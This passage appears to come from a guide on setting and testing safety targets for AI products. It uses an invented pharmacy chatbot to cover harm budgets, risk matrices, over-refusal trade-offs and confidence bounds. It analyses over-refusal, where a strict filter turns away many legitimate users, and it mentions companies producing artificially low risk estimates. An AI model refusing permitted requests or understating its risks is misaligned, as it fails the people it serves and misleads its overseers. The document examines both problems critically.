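The scores measure published frameworks, and a company may do more or less in practice than it publishes. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that scoring involves judgement and that they assessed whether commitments were present rather than how good they were. The frameworks also cover only catastrophic risks. Google, for example, has unpublished launch thresholds for child safety, and a low score for its framework is weak evidence about whether those are strict.

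The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks, collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026 for its *AI Safety Index* (2026), and a panel of seven experts graded them. Anthropic received the best grade for safety frameworks, a B-. OpenAI received a C+ and Google DeepMind a C, while DeepSeek and Mistral failed. Several companies had published fuller frameworks than before, but these sometimes lacked quantitative thresholds, independent audits or a clear statement of who makes the decision.

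The index also reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause on their own if they approached a red line, and that some made a pause depend on what competitors do. Reviewers called this a "moving goalpost". For xAI, they found no procedure that connected crossing a threshold with a decision about deployment, and without one even a precise threshold has no effect.

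The index is not fully independent of the earlier study. Its section on safety frameworks uses the same four headings as Stelling and colleagues, so a company that organises its risk management differently could do badly in both. The panel members also chose their own weights. But the finding about pause pledges doesn't depend on the grading, because anyone can check it by comparing the old and new versions of a published policy.

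### Reasons for flexible wording

Developers have reasons for avoiding fixed limits. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, points out that frameworks have to prepare for "capabilities and risks that have not yet emerged". A company that sets a numerical limit for a danger it barely understands may later find that it measured the wrong thing. Stelling and colleagues accept that phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" may be a practical response to this uncertainty, but such wording leaves outsiders unable to tell whether a company has kept its commitments.

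When a risk is uncertain, it is better to set a limit and revise it than to have none. A company can publish a numerical limit along with the evidence that would lead it to change that limit. It can also decide that a risk is too poorly understood to accept for now. NIST says that a risk management framework may not be ready to use where organisations can't yet specify a risk tolerance.

Competition is the other main reason. If one developer pauses and its rivals don't, the public may face much the same danger from the rivals' models, and the careful developer loses influence. Anthropic and OpenAI both support being able to slow or halt work on the most advanced models, and the head of Google DeepMind says he would back a pause. According to the Future of Life Institute, all of them would stop only if well-resourced companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopped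 at the same time on verifiable terms. The proposals don't define what would trigger a pause or who would judge.

This argument has some force for a danger that any of several companies could cause. But Stelling and colleagues warn that if every company ties its risk tolerance to the others', they can all loosen their limits together. The argument has no force for the invented pharmacy, because a wrong dose does the same damage whether or not another pharmacy has a worse chatbot.

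Legal penalties may also encourage companies to keep their limits vague unless regulators require measurable ones, though companies are less likely to advertise this reason. California's SB-53 requires large developers to publish a framework and provides for fines of up to $1 million per violation. What counts as a violation is still unclear, but a numerical promise is easier to break than a promise to act "as appropriate".

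### Who should set the limit

The company knows the most about its product and is accountable for the result. NIST makes executive leadership responsible for decisions about risk. But the company earns money from the launch and suffers little of the harm, so it is likely to tolerate more risk than its customers would. Moving the decision from the product team to senior management helps only a little, since both want the product to succeed.

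Users receive both the benefit and most of the harm, so they seem the natural people to ask how much risk is acceptable, but not all of them can make an informed choice. A customer who reads a warning and decides to check every dose on the packet can, while a suicidal customer hasn't weighed the assistant's failure rate against its convenience. Customers who never ask about medicines might also vote for a looser limit that affects only those who do.

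A product can also harm people who never use it, such as a baby whose parent asks about a dose, or the relatives of someone who dies. NIST notes that the communities a system harms aren't always its direct users. It recommends consulting affected communities when assessing a system, but only "as necessary per organizational risk tolerance". That condition is circular, because a company with a high tolerance could conclude that it needn't consult the people most likely to object to that tolerance. A better rule is to consult anyone who could suffer severe harm, whatever the company's tolerance.

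Regulators can represent people who have no say in how much risk is acceptable, and they can hold competitors to the same limit. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) makes this case for the United States and proposes that government agencies define hazard levels for AI and the safeguards each level requires, modeled on the categories for nuclear facilities and biological laboratories. The levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control over AI. Independent examiners would check compliance from inside the companies.

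A national scale like this makes sense for dangers that reach far beyond a company's customers. It would be too coarse for setting a limit on insults from a pharmacy's chatbot, and regulators would struggle to keep up with thousands of such products. To set a limit on wrong doses, the pharmacy should look first at the rules of its profession, as NIST advises. The most defensible arrangement is for law and professional standards to set the outer limits, and for senior management to choose a stricter number within them after hearing from the people at risk. Publishing that number would let others object to it.

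### A record for the invented pharmacy

The invented pharmacy's management wrote the following record before the team ran its first tests. The budgets assume a million conversations a month and limit the monthly average.

| | A: insulting replies | B: wrong dosage advice | C: unsafe replies to suicidal users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity | Low | Moderate | High |
| Harm budget | 5,000 a month | 100 a month | 5 a month |
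| Reasons | Most insults upset people briefly, and customers can easily switch to a member of staff | Staff give about 150 wrong doses per million conversations, and the assistant should do better | One failure could contribute to a death, but refusing to discuss suicide would also fail these customers |
| Consulted | A customer panel and the complaints team | Pharmacists, parents of young children and a care home | Crisis clinicians, people who have survived a suicide attempt and bereaved relatives |
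| Owner | Head of customer service | Chief pharmacist | Chief executive |
| Date | 1 September 2026 | 1 September 2026 | 1 September 2026 |
| Reopen if | Insults fall mainly on one group of customers | The assistant starts to read prescriptions, or a wrong dose causes permanent harm or death | A death follows an unsafe reply, or new clinical evidence changes the severity rating |

All three budgets also come up for review after six months, or sooner if traffic rises above 1.5 million conversations a month.

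The number for mode B is easier to judge when converted into injuries. The pharmacist estimates that four in 100 wrong doses need treatment and one leads to a hospital stay, so a budget of 100 wrong doses a month means accepting about four treatable injuries and one hospital stay every month. If one wrong dose in 10,000 is fatal, it also means accepting about one death every eight years. Anyone who signs the record, the parents and the care home should all see those figures. Some of them may then think the budget is too high.

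Severity weights offer another check. With weights of 1, 100 and 10,000, the full budgets come to 5,000 units of harm for insults, 10,000 for wrong doses and 50,000 for unsafe replies to suicidal users (mode C). Mode C would account for about 77% of the accepted harm, even though its budget allows the fewest incidents. Management might defend this by pointing out that the assistant also directs many suicidal customers to help. If it has no such defence, it should lower the budget for mode C or have the assistant pass these conversations to a person.

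The pharmacy's lawyers may dislike a document that accepts five unsafe replies a month to suicidal people, because it would look terrible in court or in a newspaper. But leaving the number out wouldn't make the assistant safer, and a budget of zero would mean not launching. The pharmacy could choose not to launch, since it already has a staffed service, and the record gives management a reason to consider that option seriously.

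The conditions for reopening the record deliberately exclude a failed test. The team estimates 1,000 insults (mode A), which is within budget, 200 wrong doses (mode B), which is twice the budget, and 20 unsafe replies (mode C), which is four times the budget. If results like these could reopen the budgets, the team could raise a limit whenever the assistant exceeded it. Any exception belongs in the go/no-go decision, where someone has to sign for it, and the original budget stays on file.

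## Calculating a target for each failure mode

The invented pharmacy's budgets limit how many failures may happen in a month, but its testers measure the share of triggers that lead to a failure, so the team has to convert each budget into a target the testers can check. Other organisations set targets using a risk matrix, a comparison with an earlier model or a competitor, or an outright ban on certain outputs. Teams use these methods to answer slightly different questions and may need more than one.

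### Risk matrices

Amazon's cloud-computing business, AWS, explains how to build a risk matrix, the grid of likelihood against severity, for an AI product in *Learn how to assess the risk of AI systems*. Its procedure has six steps:

1. Describe what the system is for and list everyone it affects.
2. Identify harmful events, going through aspects of responsible AI such as fairness and robustness.
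3. Define a scale for likelihood and a scale for severity, and give each cell of the grid a risk level.
4. Rate each event as if the system had no safeguards. This is the inherent risk.
5. Add the safeguards and rate each event again to find the residual risk.
6. Where several events concern the same aspect, keep the highest rating. Then decide which levels are acceptable.

The invented pharmacy's team might draw up this matrix:

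| Failures a month | Low severity | Moderate severity | High severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 or more | Medium | High | Very high |
| 100–999 | Low | Medium | High |
| 10–99 | Very low | Low | Medium |
| Fewer than 10 | Very low | Very low | Low |

If management accepts only low risks, the assistant must produce fewer than 1,000 insults, 100 wrong doses and 10 unsafe replies to suicidal users a month. Customers supply about 20,000, 40,000 and 1,000 triggers a month for these failure modes, respectively, so the target failure rates are just under 5%, 0.25% and 1%. These targets depend on where the rows begin, which the team set at 10, 100 and 1,000 because they are round numbers. If the second row had started at 50, the target for wrong doses would be half as high.

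Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, raised several more serious objections. One is that a matrix can give very different risks the same rating. The pharmacy expects 1,000 insults, 200 wrong doses and 20 unsafe replies, and the matrix rates all three as medium. With severity weights of 1, 100 and 10,000, the unsafe replies do 200 times as much harm as the insults. Cox found that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction (for example, less than 10%) of randomly chosen pairs of hazards.

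A matrix can also rank risks in the wrong order. The pharmacy's matrix rates 1,000 insults as medium and nine unsafe replies as low. With the same weights, however, the insults do 1,000 units of harm and the unsafe replies do 90,000.

Cox showed that such errors can make a matrix worse than guessing when severe events are rare and mild ones are common. *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?* (Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu, 2015) explains the argument with a two-by-two matrix. Suppose that frequency and severity each run from 0 to 1, that anything above 0.5 counts as high, and that the two always add up to 0.75. A hazard with a frequency of 0.65 and a severity of 0.1 has one high value, so the matrix rates it medium, but its risk (frequency times severity) is only 0.065. A hazard with values of 0.4 and 0.35 has no high value, so it is rated low, but its risk is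 0.14. Under these assumptions, every hazard rated medium is less risky than every hazard rated low.

Real risks often follow this pattern, because organisations work hardest to prevent the most severe events. To see how much this matters in practice, Vatanpour and colleagues built a matrix for 12 infections that blood transfusions can pass on. Frequency and severity had a correlation of −0.81, and risks within the "low" category differed by a factor of 1,000. The matrix still ranked the real infections in the right order, and the researchers found a reversal only after adding four artificial cases to fill gaps in the data.

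Careless design makes reversals more likely. *Risk management*, in the Journal of Petroleum Technology, reports that most papers in a review of published matrices assigned colours inconsistently, so some red cells were less risky than some yellow ones. Many practitioners simply use the category ranges in their company's documents.

### Repairing the matrix

Logarithmic scales, which *Improving risk matrices* (Levine, 2012) recommends, can fix some of these faults. On such a scale, each category is a fixed multiple of the one before. The reversal in the pharmacy's matrix arises because its severity weights rise by a factor of 100 while its rows rise by a factor of ten. If the weights also rose by a factor of ten (1, 10 and 100), the low cells would contain at most 999 units of harm and the medium cells at least 1,000, so a low risk could never exceed a medium one. The top row would still be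 a problem because it has no upper limit, so a million insults would still be rated medium.

*Warnings based on risk matrices* (Taggart and Wilke, 2025) describes a less obvious fault, using weather warnings as the example. Suppose the chances of moderate, severe and extreme rain are 9% each, and a warning requires a 10% chance in some category. The matrix gives no warning, although the chance of at least moderate rain is 27%. A forecast with an 11% chance of moderate rain and no chance of anything worse does produce a warning. Taggart and Wilke solve this by defining the categories as "moderate or worse" and "severe or worse", rating the likelihood of each, and using the highest resulting warning level. The pharmacy could likewise estimate how many wrong doses lead to at least a treatable injury, and how many to at least a hospital stay. Taggart and Wilke also require that the warning level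 never falls when likelihood or severity rises.

The case for keeping matrices is mainly practical. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Risk Matrices* says they quickly show which issues are most significant, so that senior managers aren't given too much detail about minor ones. Cox recommends using matrices cautiously rather than abolishing them, and Vatanpour and colleagues think a matrix should inform decisions but not drive them. That seems right for launch targets too. A matrix is a reasonable way to choose which failure modes to discuss first, but a team that already has estimates in failures per month loses information by sorting them into four rows.

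### Converting a harm budget into a target

To keep the expected number of failures within the budget, the conditional failure rate must not exceed:

target = budget / (conversations × trigger share)

The invented pharmacy's management has already set the budgets, and the team has estimated the trigger shares from the staffed chat service. Taking the measured failure rates at face value, the results for a million conversations a month are:

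| Failure mode | Budget a month | Triggers a month | Target | Measured rate | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: insulting replies | 5,000 | 20,000 | 25% | 5% | Pass |
| B: wrong dosage advice | 100 | 40,000 | 0.25% | 0.5% | Fail |
| C: unsafe replies to suicidal users | 5 | 1,000 | 0.5% | 2% | Fail |

The assistant has to halve its rate of wrong doses and cut its rate of unsafe replies to suicidal users by three quarters. The maximum rate allowed for unsafe replies is twice as high as the one for wrong doses, even though the harm is more severe, because the situations that trigger unsafe replies are much rarer.

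The main advantage of this method is that anyone can trace a target back to a number of failures that a named person accepted. Its main weakness is that the target's accuracy depends on the estimate of triggers. The experts estimated that 0.05% to 0.3% of customers show signs of suicidal thoughts, which would give a target for mode C between 1% (from the lowest estimate) and about 0.17% (from the highest). For a severe harm, calculating the target from the highest estimate is safer.

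An error in the trigger share can also help the assistant pass. If the team estimated that 2% of conversations contain a dosing question instead of 4%, the target for wrong doses would rise to 0.5% and the assistant would meet it. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) warns that limits on estimated risk may encourage companies to produce artificially low estimates. The pharmacy could reduce this incentive by having someone outside the product team estimate the trigger shares.

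Developers of the most capable models have much poorer data for the same calculation. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) estimates the expected harm from each route to a cyberattack by multiplying the number of attempts a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the harm from each success, then subtracting the harm that would have happened without AI. It starts from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90% confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion, and describes its other inputs as illustrative. It concludes that the evidence on biological weapons is too thin to support a number.

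Subtracting a baseline could change the pharmacy's result. Its staff give about 150 wrong doses per million conversations, so if every conversation with the assistant replaced one with staff, the assistant's 200 wrong doses would mean about 50 extra. That would fit within a budget of 100 extra errors. Mode B still fails because management's budget covers all the assistant's errors. A budget should always state whether it limits total errors or extra errors.

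Koessler and colleagues recommend that, until risk estimates become more reliable, companies use risk thresholds to inform decisions about frontier AI, but not as the sole basis for a strict rule. A pharmacy can rely more on its calculation, at least for wrong doses, because it can count dosing questions and check doses.

### Total harm and individual risk

If the assistant grows to ten million conversations a month, the budgets stay the same, so every target falls tenfold, to 2.5% for insults, 0.025% for wrong doses and 0.05% for unsafe replies. With its insult rate still at 5%, the assistant would now miss that target too. But a customer who asks about a dose would still have a 0.5% chance of getting a wrong answer.

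Some industries limit a rate instead of a total. Koessler and colleagues cite US aviation, where failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing should happen no more than once in a billion flight-hours. That limit stays the same when people fly more. Passengers care about the risk of their own flight, so it would be odd to call an aircraft unsafe because another airline bought the same model.

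A limit on the total can also treat large companies unfairly. Ten pharmacies with a million conversations each could together give 1,000 wrong doses a month while each stayed within a limit of 100. A single pharmacy handling the same ten million conversations would be allowed only 100. If it couldn't meet this stricter target and withdrew its assistant, its customers might turn to a smaller competitor whose assistant is worse.

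The best argument for a stricter target at a larger scale is that fixing a fault in the assistant costs about the same whether one million or ten million people use it, but prevents ten times as many injuries at the larger scale. So it is reasonable to expect more of a popular product, though not necessarily ten times more.

Limiting only the total harm makes the targets too loose when traffic is low. Suppose the pharmacy first offers the assistant to a tenth of its customers. The targets for wrong doses and unsafe replies rise to 2.5% and 5%, so the assistant passes both. The target for insults rises to 250%, which no system could fail. The smaller launch reduces the total harm, to about 20 wrong doses and two unsafe replies a month, but the assistant is no safer for the customers who use it. Anterola and colleagues similarly adjust for how a developer releases a model, multiplying the expected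 harm by less than one for restricted access and often by more than one for a model that anyone can download and modify.

A team can avoid these problems by also setting a limit on individual risk and using whichever limit gives the lower target. For insults, the pharmacy might decide that no more than one complaining customer in ten should be insulted, however few customers there are. At a million conversations a month, this 10% limit would be stricter than the 25% the budget allows, and the assistant would still pass. For severe harms, the budget should usually be the stricter limit at high traffic.

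### Comparison with a reference

A team can also set a target relative to an existing alternative, such as its previous model, a competitor or a person doing the same job. The invented pharmacy's staff get about 0.375% of dosing questions wrong (150 errors among 40,000 questions). If the assistant had to do at least as well as the staff, its target would be 0.375%, and it would miss it.

This method needs no severity weights or harm budget. It also removes some measurement errors, provided both systems answer the same prompts and the same grader labels the replies. If the grader flags twice as many replies as it should for each system, the ratio of their failure rates is still correct. Comparing the assistant with staff is harder, since customers may save their most complicated questions for a person.

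MLCommons, a consortium of companies and academic researchers, considered several ways to turn test results into grades when it designed its safety benchmark. In *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons*, Vidgen, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) note that a score of 5% unsafe responses isn't enough to tell whether a system's risk is high or low. Fixed cut-offs are easy to understand, but there was little evidence on where to put them. Rankings are easy to understand too, but they depend on which other systems are tested, so a safe system can rank low and a dangerous one high. The group chose to compare each system with a reference model, except for the best grade, which has a fixed cut-off of 0.1%.

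The current benchmark, AILuminate, keeps this approach. MLCommons (2025) announced a version 1.1 that added French, but MLCommons still lists the safety benchmark as version 1.0. It has over 24,000 prompts per language, half of them private, and covers 12 categories of hazard. The grades are:

| Grade | Share of responses that violate the standard |
|---|---|
| Excellent | Less than 0.1% |
| Very good | Less than 0.5 times the reference system's share |
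| Good | 0.5 to 1.5 times the reference system's share |
| Fair | More than 1.5 times the reference system's share |
| Poor | More than 3 times the reference system's share |

If the pharmacy used these bands with its staff as the reference, the assistant's rate of wrong doses would be 1.33 times the reference and would be rated "good", even though it is twice what management will accept under the harm budget.

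The choice of reference matters even more than the width of the bands. AILuminate's reference combines the two best-performing models among those with published weights and fewer than 15 billion parameters, according to MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model*. A "good" grade therefore means that a system is about as safe as the better small models. A less safe reference can make high grades easier to get, even if the grading scale stays the same. Suppose a system gives violating responses to 0.9% of prompts. It is "very good" against a reference with a rate of 2%, but only "fair" against one with a rate of 0.5%.

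A reference may also be safer in some categories than in others. In the first version of the benchmark, the reference rate was 0.3% for weapons of mass destruction and 3.0% for sex-related crimes. A system could fail ten times as often in the sex-related crimes category as in the weapons category and get the same grade in both. The difference reflects how often existing models fail in each category, which may have little to do with how much harm each failure does.

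If a team compares each release only with the previous one and lets it be up to 10% worse, the failure rate can more than double after eight releases. The team can prevent this by also comparing every new version with a fixed earlier version.

Competitors are a particularly risky reference point because they can all loosen their standards together. To prevent this, Anterola and colleagues propose a common minimum, measured in a shared way, that companies could exceed. A pharmacy can apply the same idea by making comparison with competitors an additional requirement. If its assistant meets its budget but is much worse than other pharmacies' assistants, a better system is evidently possible.

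AILuminate's grades can't replace the pharmacy's own targets. In the category that includes medical advice, a response violates the standard if it gives advice without a disclaimer, so a wrong dose followed by "ask your doctor" might pass. The grades also apply to ordinary prompts that don't use attack techniques. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly survey of the field, reports that several leading models received "good" or "very good" but every model tested did worse on prompts designed to get around its safeguards. MLCommons itself warns that a good result only means the tests found no critical weakness.

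### Absolute limits

For some outputs, no number of satisfied users would justify a single failure. Sexual images of children are the clearest case. Vidgen and colleagues note that thresholds would probably have to differ between hazards because some, such as creating child abuse material, carry an extremely high risk of harm. A company could set a target of zero failures for such outputs and, if testing finds any, block the launch until the team has fixed the cause.

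An absolute limit stops people from trading safety for other improvements. A product manager can't argue that a small increase in child abuse material is acceptable because the system has become faster. But an absolute limit has the same drawbacks as a ban on wrong doses for babies. No test can prove that the system will never break it, and refusing the whole subject would fail people with legitimate questions, such as a teacher worried about a pupil.

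Absolute limits should therefore cover only outputs that no legitimate user needs. They shouldn't cover information about overdoses, because a parent whose child has swallowed tablets needs it urgently. The invented pharmacy could ban replies that encourage a customer to kill themselves, and keep its budget for less clear-cut unsafe replies, such as failing to notice a hint.

Uncertainty is another reason for a ban. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) suggests that regulators could forbid AI in certain uses where estimates of risk are very uncertain, before the risk reaches a critical level. It compares this with the practices that the EU's AI Act prohibits and mentions healthcare and lending as areas that need caution. A company can apply the same principle to part of a product. If the pharmacy has tested too few questions about newborns to estimate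 how often the assistant gets their doses wrong, it can pass those questions to a pharmacist. It can lift this ban once it has better data, unlike a ban based on the nature of the output.

### The danger of a single score

Each failure mode needs its own target because the total expected harm can fall while a severe failure becomes more common. In the invented pharmacy example, insults, wrong doses and unsafe replies to suicidal customers have severity weights of 1, 10 and 100. The pharmacy's 1,000 insults, 200 wrong doses and 20 unsafe replies add up to 5,000 units of harm a month. If a new version cuts insults to 100 but raises unsafe replies to 28, the total falls to 4,900, even though eight more suicidal customers a month receive an unsafe reply.

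Steeper weights make this exchange harder but don't rule out others. With weights of 1, 100 and 10,000, eliminating every insult wouldn't offset one extra unsafe reply, but halving the number of wrong doses would offset exactly one.

Reasonable people can disagree about the weights by a factor of 100, so such exchanges may not be real improvements even when the calculated total harm goes down. They also reduce harm to some people while increasing it for others.

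Separate targets avoid this. The first version of the MLCommons benchmark similarly set the overall grade to the lowest grade in any category, so that a good result on one hazard couldn't hide a bad result on another. AILuminate bases its overall grade on the percentage of all responses that violate the standard, so a buyer should also look at the grade for each hazard. A weighted total is still useful for choosing between two versions that both meet every separate target.

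### The cost of strictness

Every safety target needs an over-refusal target beside it. Suppose the invented pharmacy adds a filter that withholds doubtful answers about doses, and tests it at three levels of strictness. About 40,000 customers a month ask about doses, and nearly all of their questions are legitimate.

| Filter | Wrong doses | Over-refusal rate | Wrong doses a month | Refusals a month |
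|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5% | 3% | 200 | 1,200 |
| Mild | 0.3% | 5% | 120 | 2,000 |
| Strict | 0.2% | 9% | 80 | 3,600 |
| Very strict | 0.1% | 30% | 40 | 12,000 |

Across the four filter settings, wrong doses fall as over-refusal rises. If the over-refusal target is 10%, only the strict setting meets both targets. If it is 6%, no setting would meet both, and adjusting the filter wouldn't help. The team would need a better model or a different way to handle difficult questions.

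The table also shows that the number of extra refusals per wrong dose prevented rises quickly as the filter gets stricter. The mild filter refuses ten more customers for each wrong dose it prevents. Moving from mild to strict adds 40 refusals per wrong dose prevented, and moving from strict to very strict adds 210. The effect of these refusals depends on what the customers do next. If they phone a pharmacist, they lose a few minutes. If more than one in 210 guesses and takes a wrong dose, moving from strict to very strict causes more wrong doses than it prevents.

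Refusing works even less well for suicidal customers, because a bare refusal may itself be unsafe. The pharmacy therefore can't meet its target for mode C by having the assistant refuse. A filter that blocks the word "overdose" would also block questions from parents in an emergency. The team should measure over-refusal separately for each failure mode, using harmless requests that resemble the dangerous ones.

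A better model can improve both measures at once. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra is a Pareto improvement over GPT-5.6 and GPT-5.5, meaning that it does better on at least one measure and worse on neither, on a chart that plots safe handling of harmful requests against helpfulness on legitimate ones. Astra was also less likely to refuse harmless requests or to add excessive or needlessly judgemental caveats. These results come from OpenAI's own tests and don't measure how often Astra would turn away a pharmacy's customers, but they do show that the trade-off in a developer's current model need not be permanent.

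Stanford HAI cites recent experiments in which training techniques meant to improve one aspect of responsible AI, such as safety, fairness or privacy, consistently made others worse. A team that retrains a model to reduce wrong doses should therefore remeasure over-refusal and the model's other failure modes.

AWS addresses these conflicts in its *Responsible AI Lens* (2025), a non-binding guide for teams that build AI products, on the page *RAIRC04-BP02 Consider trade-offs between release criteria*. It recommends mapping which metrics compete, for example in a table, and deciding what limit to set on each. It then advises teams to reconsider their thresholds in light of the product's priorities and record the final values, the conflicts and the reasons for each choice.

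The pharmacy could use the advice to reconsider thresholds as an excuse to loosen a safety target that the system has missed. It should therefore set its over-refusal targets before testing, along with its harm budgets.

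## Testing whether the system meets its targets

The invented pharmacy's assistant gave wrong doses in reply to 5 of 1,000 test prompts. That rate of 0.5% is twice the target for mode B, but luck could account for the difference. If the assistant's true rate were exactly 0.25%, it would still fail five or more prompts in about 11% of such tests. If the true rate were 1%, it would fail five or fewer in about 7% of them. (The true rate is the one the team would find if it could run an endless supply of prompts of the same kind.)

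A confidence interval gives the range of true rates that fit a result reasonably well. If the test were repeated many times, the 95% confidence intervals should contain the true rate at least 95% of the time. For 5 failures in 1,000, the 95% interval runs from about 0.16% to 1.16%. The target of 0.25% lies inside it, so the test hasn't shown whether the assistant meets the target.

### A rule for passing

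A target therefore needs a rule for which results count as a pass. Under a cautious rule, the system passes only if the upper confidence bound on its failure rate lies below the target. If the lower bound lies above the target, the test has shown that the system fails. If the target lies between the two bounds, the result is undecided. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) likewise bases acceptance on whether the evidence supports a stated criterion, and doesn't treat a favourable-looking estimate as enough.

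| Failure mode | Failures in 1,000 | 95% interval | Target | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: insulting replies | 50 | 3.7% to 6.5% | 25% | Pass |
| B: wrong dosage advice | 5 | 0.16% to 1.16% | 0.25% | Undecided |
| C: unsafe replies to suicidal users | 20 | 1.2% to 3.1% | 0.5% | Fail |

An undecided result can't count as a pass, because a team could then pass by testing less. Ten prompts without a failure wouldn't show that the assistant misses any of these targets, even though they are compatible with a true failure rate as high as 26%.

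Since a pass depends only on the upper end of the interval, the team can put the whole 5% chance of error there. The resulting one-sided bound for mode B is 1.05% instead of 1.16%. The rest of this section uses one-sided bounds. With a 95% bound, a system whose true rate is at or above the target has at most a 5% chance of passing. This doesn't mean that a system that passes has a 95% chance of being safe.

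*Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026), which proposes a protocol for evaluating AI systems, applies this kind of rule. Its evaluator raised no false alarms on 20 components. The result passed because the upper bound on the false-alarm rate, 13.9%, was below a tolerance of 20% chosen beforehand.

### How many clean tests a target needs

The smallest test that can pass is one with no failures. As with one customer's repeated conversations, the chance that n independent replies are all safe is (1 − p)^n, where p is now the true failure rate. The team wants this chance to be no more than 5% when p equals the target:

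(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

Mode C's target of 0.5% requires 598 tests without a failure, and mode B's target of 0.25% requires 1,197. The rule of three approximates these numbers. The logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small p the logarithm of 1 − p is about −p, so n is about 3/p. Similarly, after n tests without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n.

Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, derive the exact version for small medical trials, where seeing no side effects may only mean that there were few patients. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies it to AI safety tests. A clean result on the 520 prompts of AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, gives an upper bound of 0.57%, which wouldn't be low enough for mode C.

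The 5% figure is a convention, and a team can be stricter about severe harms. At 99% confidence, mode C would need 919 clean tests. Kaur suggests setting the standard of evidence by comparing the consequences of releasing an unsafe model with those of a needless delay.

A small test has a price, which is that it turns away many systems that do meet the target. If the assistant's true rate of unsafe replies were 0.25%, half of what mode C allows, it would get through 598 prompts without a failure only about 22% of the time. To have an 80% chance of passing, it would need a true rate of about 0.037%, less than a tenth of the target. The remedy is a longer test that permits some failures. For mode C the options include:

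| Failures permitted | Prompts needed | Chance of passing if the true rate is 0.25% | Chance of passing if it is 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 598 | 22% | 55% |
| 1 | about 950 | 31% | 75% |
| 3 | about 1,550 | 46% | 93% |
| 5 | about 2,100 | 57% | 98% |
| 10 | about 3,400 | 77% | over 99% |

Under each plan, a system with a 0.5% failure rate has no more than about a 5% chance of passing, so the extra prompts serve to make a good system less likely to fail the test by chance. The team has to choose one plan before it starts testing.

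The number of prompts needed to show that a system meets its target rises steeply as its true failure rate approaches the target. *CORE-RL* (2026) finds the same in tests of reinforcement-learning systems. For example, the pharmacy's strict filter cuts wrong doses to 0.2%, which is just inside mode B's target. The team would need roughly 57,000 dosing questions to have an 80% chance of showing that the assistant meets that target. Making the assistant much better than the target usually takes less work than proving that it is slightly better.

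### The pharmacy's retest

The hypothetical team fixes the faults that caused the wrong doses and unsafe replies, then writes new prompts to test for both failure modes. Pharmacists and crisis clinicians read every reply.

| Failure mode | Failures | Upper bound | Target | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B: wrong dosage advice | 1 in 1,200 | 0.40% | 0.25% | Undecided |
| C: unsafe replies to suicidal users | 0 in 600 | 0.498% | 0.5% | Pass |

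Mode C passes by the narrowest of margins. Mode B doesn't pass, although its measured rate of 0.083% is only a third of the target. With one failure, it would have needed about 1,900 prompts. The assistant may well be good enough, but the test hasn't shown it. (Mode A needs a retest too, but it was so far below its target that 100 prompts would probably be enough.)

The best-known method for calculating error bars would have wrongly passed mode B. It assumes that the results follow a bell curve, and for 1 failure in 1,200 it gives an upper bound of 0.22%. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) shows why this method is unreliable with small samples. When a test produces no failures, the interval has zero width, as if the team had proved that the failure rate is zero. In the paper's simulations with 100 questions, intervals that should have contained the true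 rate 95% of the time did so only 92.5% of the time. The problem is worse for rare failures because the test contains so few of them.

Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval or a simple Bayesian one, and *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) reports that Wilson and Jeffreys intervals work best for pass-or-fail data. The bounds used here are Clopper-Pearson, which Bowyer and colleagues consider too wide for general use, but erring on the wide side seems reasonable for a severe harm. Mode B fails under any of these methods, since its upper bound is 0.37% with Wilson and 0.33% with Jeffreys. The team should still name its method before it sees the results, because the choice can matter. Mode C, for example, would have needed only about 385 clean tests with Jeffreys instead of 598.

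All these calculations account only for random error. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* points out that collecting more observations doesn't correct for unrepresentative prompts, a biased grader or a false assumption of independence.

### Correcting for the grader's mistakes

Few teams can afford to have experts read every reply, so a language model often does the grading. Suppose the true failure rate is 0.5%, and the grader catches 80% of unsafe replies but also flags 1% of safe ones. In 100,000 replies, it flags 400 of the 500 unsafe ones and 995 of the 99,500 safe ones. The reported failure rate is then about 1.4%, nearly three times the true rate, and about 71% of the flagged replies are actually safe.

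If the team knows both error rates, it can work backwards. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) gives a version for failure rates:

true rate = (reported rate − false-flag rate) / (catch rate − false-flag rate)

Here it gives (0.01395 − 0.01) / (0.80 − 0.01) = 0.005, which is the correct 0.5%.

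In practice, the team has to estimate the grader's error rates from a calibration set, a sample of replies that both people and the grader have labelled. Lee and colleagues therefore calculate an interval that accounts for uncertainty from both the test set and the calibration set. They simulated a poor grader with 1,000 test items and 200 calibration items. Intervals based on the raw score almost never contained the true value, except at a few values, while the corrected intervals contained it close to 95% of the time.

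For rare failures, however, the correction is very sensitive to the false-flag rate. If the grader in the example really flags 1.2% of safe replies instead of 1%, the same reported rate corresponds to a true rate of 0.25%. If it flags 0.8%, the true rate is 0.75%. People would have to label about 9,500 safe replies to measure the false-flag rate to within 0.2 percentage points, whereas the pharmacy needed only 1,800 labels for its entire retest.

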